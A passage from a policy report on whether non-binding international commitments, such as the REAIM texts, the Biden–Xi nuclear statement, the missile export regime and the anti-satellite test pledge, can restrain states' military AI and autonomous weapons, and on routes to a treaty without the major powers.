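Commentators have offered several explanations for the general fall in support. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. Several delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland and the momentum the summit lost when it was postponed from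 2025.

Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, gave a different explanation, saying that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a text without legal force. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries.

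The list of endorsers is consistent with both accounts. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are missing from Spain's list, but they co-sponsored the UN resolution in December 2025, so they clearly don't object to discussing military AI. Their heavy dependence on American protection fits the delegates' explanation. Afina's explanation also fits, because the resolution only arranged a meeting, while the A Coruña text contains advice for armies. Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the A Coruña text.

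### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. The statement does not cover autonomous weapons, although Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement to prohibit AI control of them. The two leaders set up no inspections and did not define "control".

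China had refused the Seoul text only two months before, and the difference in wording may explain why. The Seoul clause covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision. If a program examined radar data and warned a president of incoming missiles, the president would still decide, perhaps within minutes and with little else to go on, so the arrangement would comply with the Lima statement. The Seoul clause would also require a person to control the warning.

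The United States had itself dropped a similar clause from its Political Declaration. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that the February 2023 version had a provision on AI and nuclear weapons. The November version does not have one.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than either in resolution 80/23, which Mexico introduced. It demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

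The promise that nuclear powers have accepted is therefore the narrowest one, and it is nearly impossible to check. A state could break it by installing software in a command centre closed to foreigners. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and it is uncertain how committed his successor feels to the statement. The statement may still have some value, because neither side has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

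### Regional declarations and the General Assembly

In most regional declarations, states promise to work for a treaty but not to limit their own weapons. In February 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, and agreed to promote urgent negotiation of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Caribbean governments adopted a similar declaration that September, and West African governments followed in April 2024.

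Governments speak and vote in public, so it is fairly easy to see whether they keep this kind of promise. Argentina joined thirteen other delegations in proposing a draft protocol in May 2023 but abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Argentina had elected a new president between the proposal and the vote. The declarations have strengthened the majority for a treaty, but few of the states behind them make such weapons.

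The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a separate series of UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI other than autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), adopted in December as resolution 79/239, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on military AI more broadly.

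A year later, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly decided only to hold three days of informal exchanges. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The consultations took place in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and a South Korean ambassador suggested that governments think about next steps before the Assembly met in the autumn.

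A pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill would be far stricter than anything in the REAIM texts. It would cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons, so an army that used Maven to choose human targets could hardly say it was keeping the pledge.

### Has an endorsement changed any army's policy?

It is difficult to find an army that changed its practices because its government endorsed one of these texts. This is partly because diplomats base them on existing policies. Steene and Jenks trace the Political Declaration's clause on bias to the Pentagon's existing ethical principles and note that NATO has a very similar one. They compare the clause on senior officials to the reviews that a Pentagon directive already required. For the United States and most of its allies, endorsing the declaration meant agreeing to what their policies already contained.

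Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on "dependable" AI in November 2024, a year after the declaration and two months after the Seoul summit. The directive puts into practice ethical principles that the ministry had published in June 2022, before both, so its timing doesn't show that either one led to it.

These promises are more likely to affect countries that had no policy on military AI. At the REAIM summit in The Hague, governments invited one another to develop national frameworks, and a small defence ministry might well copy its first framework from a REAIM text. The working groups under the Political Declaration were supposed to help countries develop such frameworks, so losing the groups matters more than losing a few signatures. Horowitz and Kahn want the REAIM summits to take over some of the groups' training and advice.

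The clearest results so far are more meetings and reports. The Dutch government set up a Global Commission on military AI after the summit in The Hague, and the summits' founders raised the subject at the UN General Assembly. These steps may eventually influence armies, but they aren't evidence that armies have shown restraint.

The best evidence about whether political commitments restrain states is discouraging, because the United States wrote the Political Declaration and then dropped its follow-up process within two years. In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and promises to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", according to Just Security. The strategy allows "any lawful use". A new government might have left a treaty too, but it would have had to give notice first, whereas the United States could abandon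 this process by not calling the next meeting.

### Proposals to limit the spread

None of the endorsed texts contains a promise to build fewer autonomous weapons or to refuse to sell them. Several proposals would come closer.

| Proposal | What states would promise | Who would have to join | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-German declaration (2017) | Humans make the final decisions on lethal force | The main makers and users | Rarely, since outsiders cannot see who decided |
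| Code of conduct | Common practices on testing, legal review and reporting | The main makers and users | Missing or empty reports |
| Restraint on exports | No sales to buyers likely to misuse the weapons | All major exporters, including Israel, Türkiye and China | Wreckage and shipping records, but not for software |
| No transfers to armed groups | No autonomous weapons or conversion kits for them | Above all, states that arm such groups | Wreckage that investigators can trace to a supplier |
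| Agreement on incidents | Rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces | Two rivals would be enough | The other side's own sensors |
| Global Commission's nuclear agreement | Humans authorise any nuclear strike | The nine nuclear-armed states | Almost never |

In November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration to the CCW's expert group. It would say that humans should make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A code of conduct could follow, with voluntary exchanges of information. The two countries sought a compromise between governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new measures, but campaigners for a ban thought the proposal much too weak. The parties instead adopted the eleven guiding principles, which include some of the same points.

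The experts could still draft a code, because the mandate of November 2026 allows a non-binding instrument. Regular reports would be its most useful part. If each state had to describe how it reviews and tests its weapons, others could at least compare the answers and see which states had sent none, though they could not tell whether the answers were true. The code would do little to limit the number of weapons, since an army that tests a drone thoroughly can still buy a hundred thousand of them.

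Export restraint deals with proliferation more directly, but, as in a cartel, an exporter that doesn't hold back gains customers from those that do. Neither Israel, which has sold the Harpy for decades, nor China, which sells many of the world's drones and components, endorsed the A Coruña text. Export restraint would also do little about drones that become autonomous only after a software update, because a buyer with competent programmers could write the update itself.

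More governments could probably agree not to give autonomous weapons to militias and terrorists, since hardly any state wants such groups to have them. At UN consultations in New York in May 2025, participants welcomed the chance to discuss this risk, Bruun and colleagues report. The Seoul clause on "irresponsible actors" has a similar aim, but it doesn't name anyone, and a government that arms a militia abroad presumably considers that militia responsible. A useful pledge would have to cover all armed groups, or at least all those a state does not command.

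A state's promise not to supply a weapon might not stop its delivery, even though investigators can sometimes trace a complete weapon from its wreckage. The UN's experts found the Kargu-2 in Libya despite an arms embargo that legally bound every state. Investigators could prove little from wreckage if an armed group had bought ordinary drones and downloaded the targeting software.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by the American defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. It is modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for dangerous encounters at sea. If an uncrewed boat turned sharply towards a foreign destroyer, the destroyer's captain could not tell whether somebody had ordered an attack, the software had made a mistake or the boat was avoiding a fishing net.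 Under an agreement, the two navies might promise to keep such boats at a distance, mark them clearly and talk quickly after a near miss.

This is the easiest promise to check, because the victim of a breach is there to see it. In the simple model of restraint, the delay before discovery, *k*, is close to zero. Nobody has to read code or find out whether a person was steering, since the rule applies to what the boat does. The promise also needs only two governments to begin. The closest thing in the A Coruña text is a suggestion that states consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

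The agreement would make autonomous weapons less likely to start a war by accident, but it would not limit how many of them a navy builds. A navy might even be more willing to deploy them, because it would have less reason to fear an incident.

The Global Commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. According to RSIS, the A Coruña text includes two of the report's five core recommendations: basing military AI on ethics and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The governments left out the other three, which were a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear launches, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

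RSIS is not surprised by the omissions, because nuclear powers don't want conditions on their arsenals and new institutions cost money. But a permanent forum would have ended the reliance on individual governments to hold meetings. The Political Declaration depended on the State Department to organise its meetings, and the REAIM summits depend on a country volunteering to host. Nobody had announced another summit by the time the one in A Coruña ended.

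## Have non-binding promises limited other weapons?

The oldest REAIM text dates from 2023, so the summits' promises have had little time to change armies. Governments have been making similar promises about missiles, nuclear shells, satellites and drones since the 1980s, and one exchange of promises led governments to take thousands of weapons out of service. A promise can also become legally binding without a treaty, if the government meant to bind itself when it made the promise or if states in general came to treat it as a legal duty.

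### When a government's word becomes an obligation

The leading case began in 1973, when Australia and New Zealand went to court to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In 1974, before the court ruled, French leaders announced in a communiqué, a letter, a UN speech and several press appearances that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)*, the International Court of Justice (1974) held by nine votes to six that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object, because these statements together bound France to stop.

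The judges reasoned that a public declaration, oral or written, binds a state if the state intends it to, even if no other state accepts it or offers anything in return. Courts should interpret a declaration narrowly if it would limit a state's freedom of action, but a state that has bound itself cannot reconsider whenever it likes.

The Court found rather easily that France intended to be bound. In an early note, France said the tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", a phrase New Zealand regarded as an escape clause. The French defence minister dropped the phrase in October, but New Zealand's prime minister still complained in November that France had given no assurance. France never accepted that any rule of law required it to stop. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, suggests that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling, which gave the judges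 a good reason to find a promise instead.

France has held no atmospheric nuclear test since 1974, when it promised to stop. But its ministers said at the time that the programme was advanced enough to continue underground, so France may have promised only what it was going to do anyway. The same doubt applies to most promises about weapons.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later drew general rules from this judgment and a handful of other cases. Under its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a binding declaration must be public, show a will to be bound, use "clear and specific terms" and come from someone with the authority to make it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have that authority automatically, and other ministers may have it in their own fields.

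A state can withdraw a binding declaration, though not arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how much other states have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Other states' reactions also matter in judging whether a promise is binding. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers gave assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against states without them, though four of the five made exceptions. Many non-nuclear states doubted that the assurances were binding, and the International Law Commission thought the wording showed that they were not.

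Hardly any statement about autonomous weapons would pass this test. The American-led Political Declaration says that endorsers "will" implement its measures, but it was presented as non-binding, so it shows no intention to be legally bound. The two presidents who issued the Lima statement on nuclear weapons clearly had the authority to commit their states, but they affirmed a need for human control without promising to maintain it. China's support for a narrow ban is a position on a future treaty and does not commit China in the meantime.

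Britain has come closer to a binding promise. Its Ministry of Defence wrote in 2017 that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". That wording described current plans, much as "in the normal course of events" did, and a court reading it restrictively would probably not treat it as a permanent duty. To bind itself, a government would have to announce something like "our forces will never use a weapon that selects people as targets, and other states may rely on this". No major military power is known to have done so.

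### When practice becomes custom

Customary law requires a general practice that states accept as law, and the practice and its acceptance each need separate evidence. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), practice includes what states say and do, and sometimes what they refrain from doing. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old.

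Nuclear weapons show how hard it is to establish that states refrain from using a weapon because they believe the law requires it. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it is ever lawful to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No state had used one in war since 1945, and opponents argued that this restraint showed that states felt legally obliged not to. Defenders of the weapons replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence, and that the circumstances for doing so had fortunately not arisen. The International Court of Justice (1996) found states "profoundly divided" over whether the restraint reflected a legal obligation, so it could not conclude that they accepted a ban as law.

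The Court then considered the General Assembly's resolutions, which had described the use of nuclear weapons as illegal since 1961. Resolutions can be evidence of what states accept as law, but although several of these passed, many states had voted against them or abstained. The judges also noticed that in the 1961 resolution the Assembly had applied general rules to nuclear weapons. If a specific ban had already existed, the Assembly could have cited it.

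The judges saw a legal conviction starting to form, but they thought the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was holding it back. A small group of states had thus prevented a general ban, even though none of them had used the weapon for half a century.

The case for a customary ban is weaker in almost every respect for autonomous weapons than for nuclear weapons. There is no record of restraint, since navies have kept automatic guns on their ships for decades and Israel has long exported the Harpy. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons did win more support, passing by 164 votes to 6, whereas its 1961 resolution on nuclear weapons passed by 55 to 20, with 26 abstentions. But the Assembly has not declared autonomous weapons illegal; it has called for work towards negotiations, which suggests that most states think the rule does not yet exist.

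Resolution 80/57 has the same weakness as the 1961 resolution, because its rule against weapons that cannot comply with the law of war only applies existing law to a particular kind of weapon. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against Resolution 80/57, so the practice of its supporters is hardly representative of that of the states that make these weapons.

A narrower customary rule, that people must keep some control or judgement over the use of force, is more plausible. Nearly every government claims to do this already, and none blocked the September 2026 report that described it as necessary. Türkiye evidently saw that such a rule could form when it put on record that the report's wording set no new standard. That one statement would not exempt it permanently, because a state must object clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. But if each state can choose its own form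 of control, as Russia wants, even a rule that bound every state would forbid very little.

The statements on autonomous weapons have not become law by either route, so any restraint they produce must come from politics. Past promises about other weapons give some idea of how much restraint to expect.

### Missile exports and the Condor II

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the most durable of these promises. The United States and six allies set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It is informal and places no legal duties on its 35 members.

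According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), members of the regime keep a common list of technology in two categories. The more sensitive category includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should consider applications to export these with "a strong presumption to deny" and approve them only rarely. They should never export a factory for making them. Members have more freedom with the second category, which covers components and smaller systems. Members also tell each other which exports they have refused, so that a rejected buyer cannot quietly try another country.

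Argentina's Condor II is the usual example of the Missile Technology Control Regime's success. In the 1980s the Argentine air force was developing a two-stage missile to carry about half a tonne some 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq helped to pay for it, and West German and Italian companies supplied much of the expertise. After 1987 the companies' governments tightened their export controls, and in 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born engineer who was trying to ship missile materials to Egypt. Egypt then pulled out. Argentina cancelled the missile in 1991, had the parts destroyed abroad and joined the regime in 1993.

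Argentina had several other reasons to cancel the Condor. Carlos Menem, who became president in 1989, wanted good relations with Washington and help with a debt crisis. He also wanted to bring the armed forces under control after a series of mutinies. Iraq could no longer pay for anything after the UN imposed an embargo in 1990. The United States also pressed Argentina directly to give up the project. The export controls probably made the Condor slower and more expensive to develop, and so easier for Menem to abandon, but they probably would not have stopped a government determined to finish it.

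The Missile Technology Control Regime did not stop North Korea, which never joined, from selling missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan, nor did it stop India from building its own. The regime worked best against projects that depended on its members' technology, and it could restrain even countries that had promised nothing, such as Argentina.

Although the guidelines are voluntary, members enforce them through national export laws, and a company that exports a missile engine without a licence commits a crime. Since 1990 American law has also provided for sanctions on foreign companies that trade in the controlled technology, so these companies could be penalised even when their governments were not.

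### How the United States loosened the rules for drones

The same regime has done much less to limit drones. Until 2020 the United States treated large drones like cruise missiles, and it sold drones in the sensitive category only to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* reports that the United States refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both bought armed drones from China instead. China is not a member of the regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines.

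From 2017 the United States proposed that members relax the rules for some drones. It revised the proposal repeatedly to meet their objections, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced, without the members' agreement, that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the less sensitive category, which removed the presumption that their export would be denied. The Biden administration kept the policy.

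In September 2025 the State Department went further. It now treats large drones like F-16 fighter jets instead of missiles, and decides each sale on its merits (Gordon, 2025, *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). An official hoped to make the United States "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to ..." (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). One likely result is the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

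The United States stayed in the regime, and the State Department still calls it an important part of national security policy. The United States could reinterpret its promise without anyone's approval because each member interprets the guidelines for itself. A party to a treaty can also interpret the text loosely, but other parties can then accuse it of a breach and sometimes take it to court.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the "targeted proliferation" of American missiles and drones as "part of the solution". If a country can buy a similar drone from China, an American refusal only moves the sale to a seller that may ask fewer questions, whereas the United States monitors how buyers use its weapons and forbids them to pass the weapons on. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned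 in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could help to justify loosening them for missiles later. Both views could be right, since each sale may be better than a refusal even if selling weakens the regime as a whole.

The regime's rules do not depend on whether a drone is autonomous. A Reaper is in the sensitive category because of its size, although people fly it remotely. A small drone that hunts its own targets twenty kilometres behind the front normally has too short a range for either category of complete drone. The regime would need an entirely different criterion to limit autonomous weapons.

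### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The largest reductions followed from two speeches. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, mainly artillery shells and missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced very similar measures. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

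The United States had brought its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons home by July 1992. The Soviet and then Russian armed forces moved their tactical warheads out of the other republics by spring 1992 and destroyed many of them over the following years. The totals are uncertain because Moscow has never published them, but outside estimates are in the thousands of warheads on each side. No treaty required either country to take these steps, and inspectors did not verify them.

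Both governments had clear reasons to act. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so the United States no longer needed nuclear shells in Germany to stop an invading army. The failed coup in Moscow in August had raised the fear that unauthorised people might get hold of warheads scattered across a disintegrating country. The lack of legal form was an advantage in this case, because a treaty would have taken years to negotiate and ratify, and the Soviet Union had only three months left.

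The promises still mattered despite these motives. The United States would probably have withdrawn most of its shells from Germany anyway, but Gorbachev's generals had more reason to hold on to theirs, and he could point to Bush's speech when he overruled them. A public announcement by one side also made it easier for the other to follow. In the simple model of mutual restraint, each side's benefit from keeping the weapons had fallen so far that it hardly needed to worry about being cheated.

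The weakness of these promises appeared in 2004, when an American official complained that Russia had not carried out all of those covering its ground forces. The Russian foreign ministry replied that Russia had nearly finished, and that the promises were in any case gestures of goodwill, not obligations. Under the 2006 principles, the ministry may well have been right that they were not binding. Russia still has a large stock of tactical nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short of its promises. In 2023 it announced that it was placing some of these weapons in Belarus. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would undo part of its own withdrawal.

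### The pledge not to destroy satellites

Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles launched from the ground, the air or the sea: the United States, Russia, China and India. The debris can stay in orbit for decades and threatens everybody's spacecraft. China's 2007 test left more than 3,500 trackable pieces, over 2,500 of which were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

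The following April the United States promised not to carry out tests of this kind. In December 2022 the General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9, but China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reported. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, but of the four countries that had run such a test, only the United States has joined.

The US anti-satellite commitment is the best drafted of the five promises. Anyone with the right radar can see a collision that scatters debris, and the state responsible would find it hard to hide its role. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) records that the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". It is also specific enough to pass part of the test for a binding declaration. But the vice-president announced it, not the president,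 and American officials have presented it as the start of a norm. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* describes it as a promise that any administration can drop. Two members of Congress introduced resolutions in support of the UN vote in 2022, but the resolutions lapsed.

In 1985 Congress barred the United States from testing weapons against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, which gave reciprocal restraint the force of domestic law. The next year Ronald Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

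The United States has kept its promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but this has required little change in its behaviour. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) observes that the pledge "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy" since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that since the Cold War the United States had not declared any intention to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The pledge also still allows a state to develop anti-satellite missiles, test them against imaginary targets or fire them at real satellites in a war.

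Competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. The US Air Force secretary said in 2026 that the country now has "on-orbit space control weapons". In October China fired an interceptor from a satellite, apparently at a missile launched from Earth. AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) calls this the first test of its kind. It is unclear whether the interceptor hit anything, or whether the missile was its target. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) quotes the American commander in the Pacific as saying that the launch was meant to disguise the test. China had made no such pledge, and the American one covers only missiles that destroy satellites. A pledge this narrow is easy to check, but a state can keep it while developing other space weapons.

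### Armed drones and bombs in towns

The remaining two declarations have had far less visible effect. In October 2016 the United States persuaded more than forty governments to endorse a one-page declaration on the export and use of armed drones, and the number later passed fifty. They agreed that international law applies to drones, that exporters should consider a buyer's record of respecting its obligations, and that some openness about sales was desirable. They also acknowledged that every state has a legitimate interest in making, selling and acquiring armed drones.

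China and Israel, two of the leading exporters, did not join the declaration. The endorsers meant to work out more detailed international standards but never adopted any. In April 2018 the United States replaced its own export policy with a more permissive one. There is no well-documented case of a government refusing to sell a drone because of the declaration, and Türkiye and China went on to sell armed drones to dozens of countries. The declaration is a discouraging precedent for a political promise on exporting autonomous weapons, and the closest one available.

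The declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas has more substance. Ireland led the negotiations, and more than eighty states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed it in Dublin in November 2022. Artillery and large bombs kill many civilians when armies use them in towns, even when each attack is aimed at a military target. Endorsers promised that their armed forces would adopt policies to help avoid civilian harm, including by "restricting or refraining as appropriate from" using such weapons where they may be expected to harm civilians. They also agreed to collect data, assist victims and meet regularly to review progress.

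Russia and Israel did not endorse the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, and the bombardment of towns in Ukraine and Gaza accounts for much of the civilian harm since. The declaration failed to recruit the states that mattered most, but this is little evidence of whether it has restrained the states that joined.

The phrase "as appropriate" makes it very hard to identify a breach by an endorser. The American missile that destroyed the school in Minab was an explosive weapon in a populated area. If the people who approved the strike believed old data that showed a military compound, the United States could argue that they had not expected to harm civilians. A critic would have to show that their procedures for checking targets were inadequate, which is a fair but complicated complaint.

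The Pentagon published a detailed plan to reduce civilian harm in August 2022, three months before the conference in Dublin, so the declaration did not cause the plan. The American endorsement also did not stop a new administration from moving in 2025 to close the centre that the Pentagon had created under the plan.

### What statistics can and cannot show

Researchers usually measure the effect of a promise by comparing states that made it with states that did not. This comparison is badly misleading when states promise what they already intend to do. Suppose that 60 out of 100 countries have no plans to test a weapon and 40 do. Fifty of the 60 pledge not to test, which they can do without changing their plans, and so do five of the 40. If the pledge has no effect, all 40 still go ahead. Then 5 of the 55 countries that made the pledge test the weapon (9%), compared with 35 of the other 45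 (78%), so the pledge appears to have reduced testing by almost 90% among the countries that made it.

Treaties have the same problem, because governments may accept rules they would have followed anyway. Earlier research had found that governments generally respected an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions once they had formally accepted it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein accounted statistically for governments' reasons for accepting the rule, including unobserved ones, and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain them.

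In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for each state's estimated willingness to join treaties in general. But this treaty is binding and has inspectors, so the finding does not necessarily apply to a non-binding declaration without inspectors.

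Direct evidence on voluntary promises is scarce. The closest case is the European Union's code of conduct on arms exports, which was a political commitment from 1998 until 2008, when governments made its criteria binding. In *Market Imperative Meets Normative Power* (2013), Jennifer Erickson analysed European arms exports statistically and found little sign that a buyer's human rights record affected them, even though governments had agreed under the code to consider it.

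The five promises are too few and too different for such a comparison, but a rough calculation is possible for satellites. American missiles destroyed two satellites between September 1985 and April 2022, an average of one every 18.3 years. Even without the pledge, the chance of none between then and December 2026 would be *e*^(−4.6/18.3), or about 78%, if such events were random and continued at that rate. The American record since 2022 is therefore almost no evidence that the pledge restrained anyone.

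The worldwide figures are only slightly more informative. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed a satellite between 2007 and 2021, about one every four years, and no country is known to have done so since. Even if countries had kept destroying satellites at that rate, there would be around a 30% chance of a gap this long. Three of the four also made no promise to stop. The debris may have deterred them, or they may have realised, as the Secure World Foundation argues, that a missile is a poor weapon against a network of hundreds of satellites.

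### What the successful cases had in common

The evidence that non-binding promises changed what states did is strongest for the missile regime and the nuclear withdrawals, although other causes contributed in both cases. Two partial successes are weak evidence for a general theory, but they share four features that the declarations on drones and on explosive weapons mostly lack.

| | The states that controlled the weapon joined | Everyone could tell what was covered | Those who promised gave up little | National laws or orders carried it out |
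|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports (1987) | Mostly, at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear withdrawals (1991) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite tests (2022) | One of four | Yes | Yes | As policy, not law |
| Drone exports (2016) | No | No | Yes | Only existing export laws |
| Explosive weapons in towns (2022) | Some | No | Partly | In some countries |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Not yet | No, for most uses | In some countries |

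Verification is not among the four. Nobody inspected the 1991 withdrawals, and the satellite pledge has changed little even though it is easy to check. Detecting cheating matters most when states are tempted to cheat, and in the successful cases they were not very tempted. The same promises might have failed if the weapons had been more useful.

Of the conditions that help non-binding promises limit a weapon, control of supply is the one autonomous weapons meet least. In 1987 seven governments could deny Argentina the parts for a long-range missile. A drone that finds its own targets needs a camera, a cheap computer and software that a buyer can copy, and many countries make all three. Export restraint could still delay the larger systems, such as long-range loitering munitions and uncrewed fighter aircraft, if Israel, Türkiye and China took part.

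Clarity is easier to achieve. The September 2026 description of an autonomous weapon gives governments a common starting point, but a pledge also needs a limit that outsiders can recognise, such as "no nuclear weapon on a surface ship". "Appropriate human judgement" isn't such a limit. A rule about where an army uses the weapons, such as never in a town, would be clearer, though it would still be hard to prove from the wreckage that a drone had picked its own target.

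National implementation is the condition that some countries already meet, at least in form. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons, and export authorities license military drones, so a government that made a promise would have officials who could carry it out.

The most serious obstacle to a similar promise on autonomous weapons is that armies want them. Bush gave up shells that his army no longer needed. Ukraine and Russia want autonomous weapons because jamming defeats remotely piloted ones, and the United States is building a command around uncrewed forces. States could easily promise restraint only for uses that armies do not much want, such as letting software launch a nuclear weapon. The nuclear powers could probably keep that promise, but it would not restrict the autonomous drones in Ukraine.

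## Would a treaty without the major powers restrain them?

The voluntary promises that worked best had the support of the states that controlled the weapon. But some campaigners now want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that the main military powers would probably refuse to join. Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028 under the November 2026 mandate, and Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them "elsewhere".

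### Two ways around the veto

The UN General Assembly could vote to open negotiations. It would need a simple majority, or two-thirds if it treated the matter as an important question, and abstentions do not count. The Assembly did this for nuclear weapons in December 2016, by 113 votes to 35. Any UN member could attend the conference that followed, and two-thirds of those voting could adopt a text. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, and none has joined the treaty that the conference adopted in 2017.

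The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly had imposed the consensus rule on that conference, partly to satisfy the United States, so the sponsors of a mandate on autonomous weapons would have to keep such a rule out of their resolution.

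The other route needs only a government willing to host the talks. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, used it against anti-personnel mines after the CCW had agreed to only modest limits. In October 1996 he hosted 50 states in Ottawa, then closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Only those that accepted this aim could participate fully in the final negotiations, and they could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The others refused, the Americans gave up, and 122 states signed in December 1997.

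The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, is an even closer precedent. In November 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway immediately announced its own talks, and 107 states adopted the convention in Dublin eighteen months later.

| | CCW | General Assembly mandate | Conference of willing states |
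|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The 128 parties | Any UN member | Governments that accept the host's aim |
| How they adopt a text | No party objects | Normally by two-thirds, unless the mandate requires consensus | By rules they choose, so far two-thirds |
| Main weakness | One party can block everything | Opponents can come and weaken the text | Outsiders can say they had no part in it |

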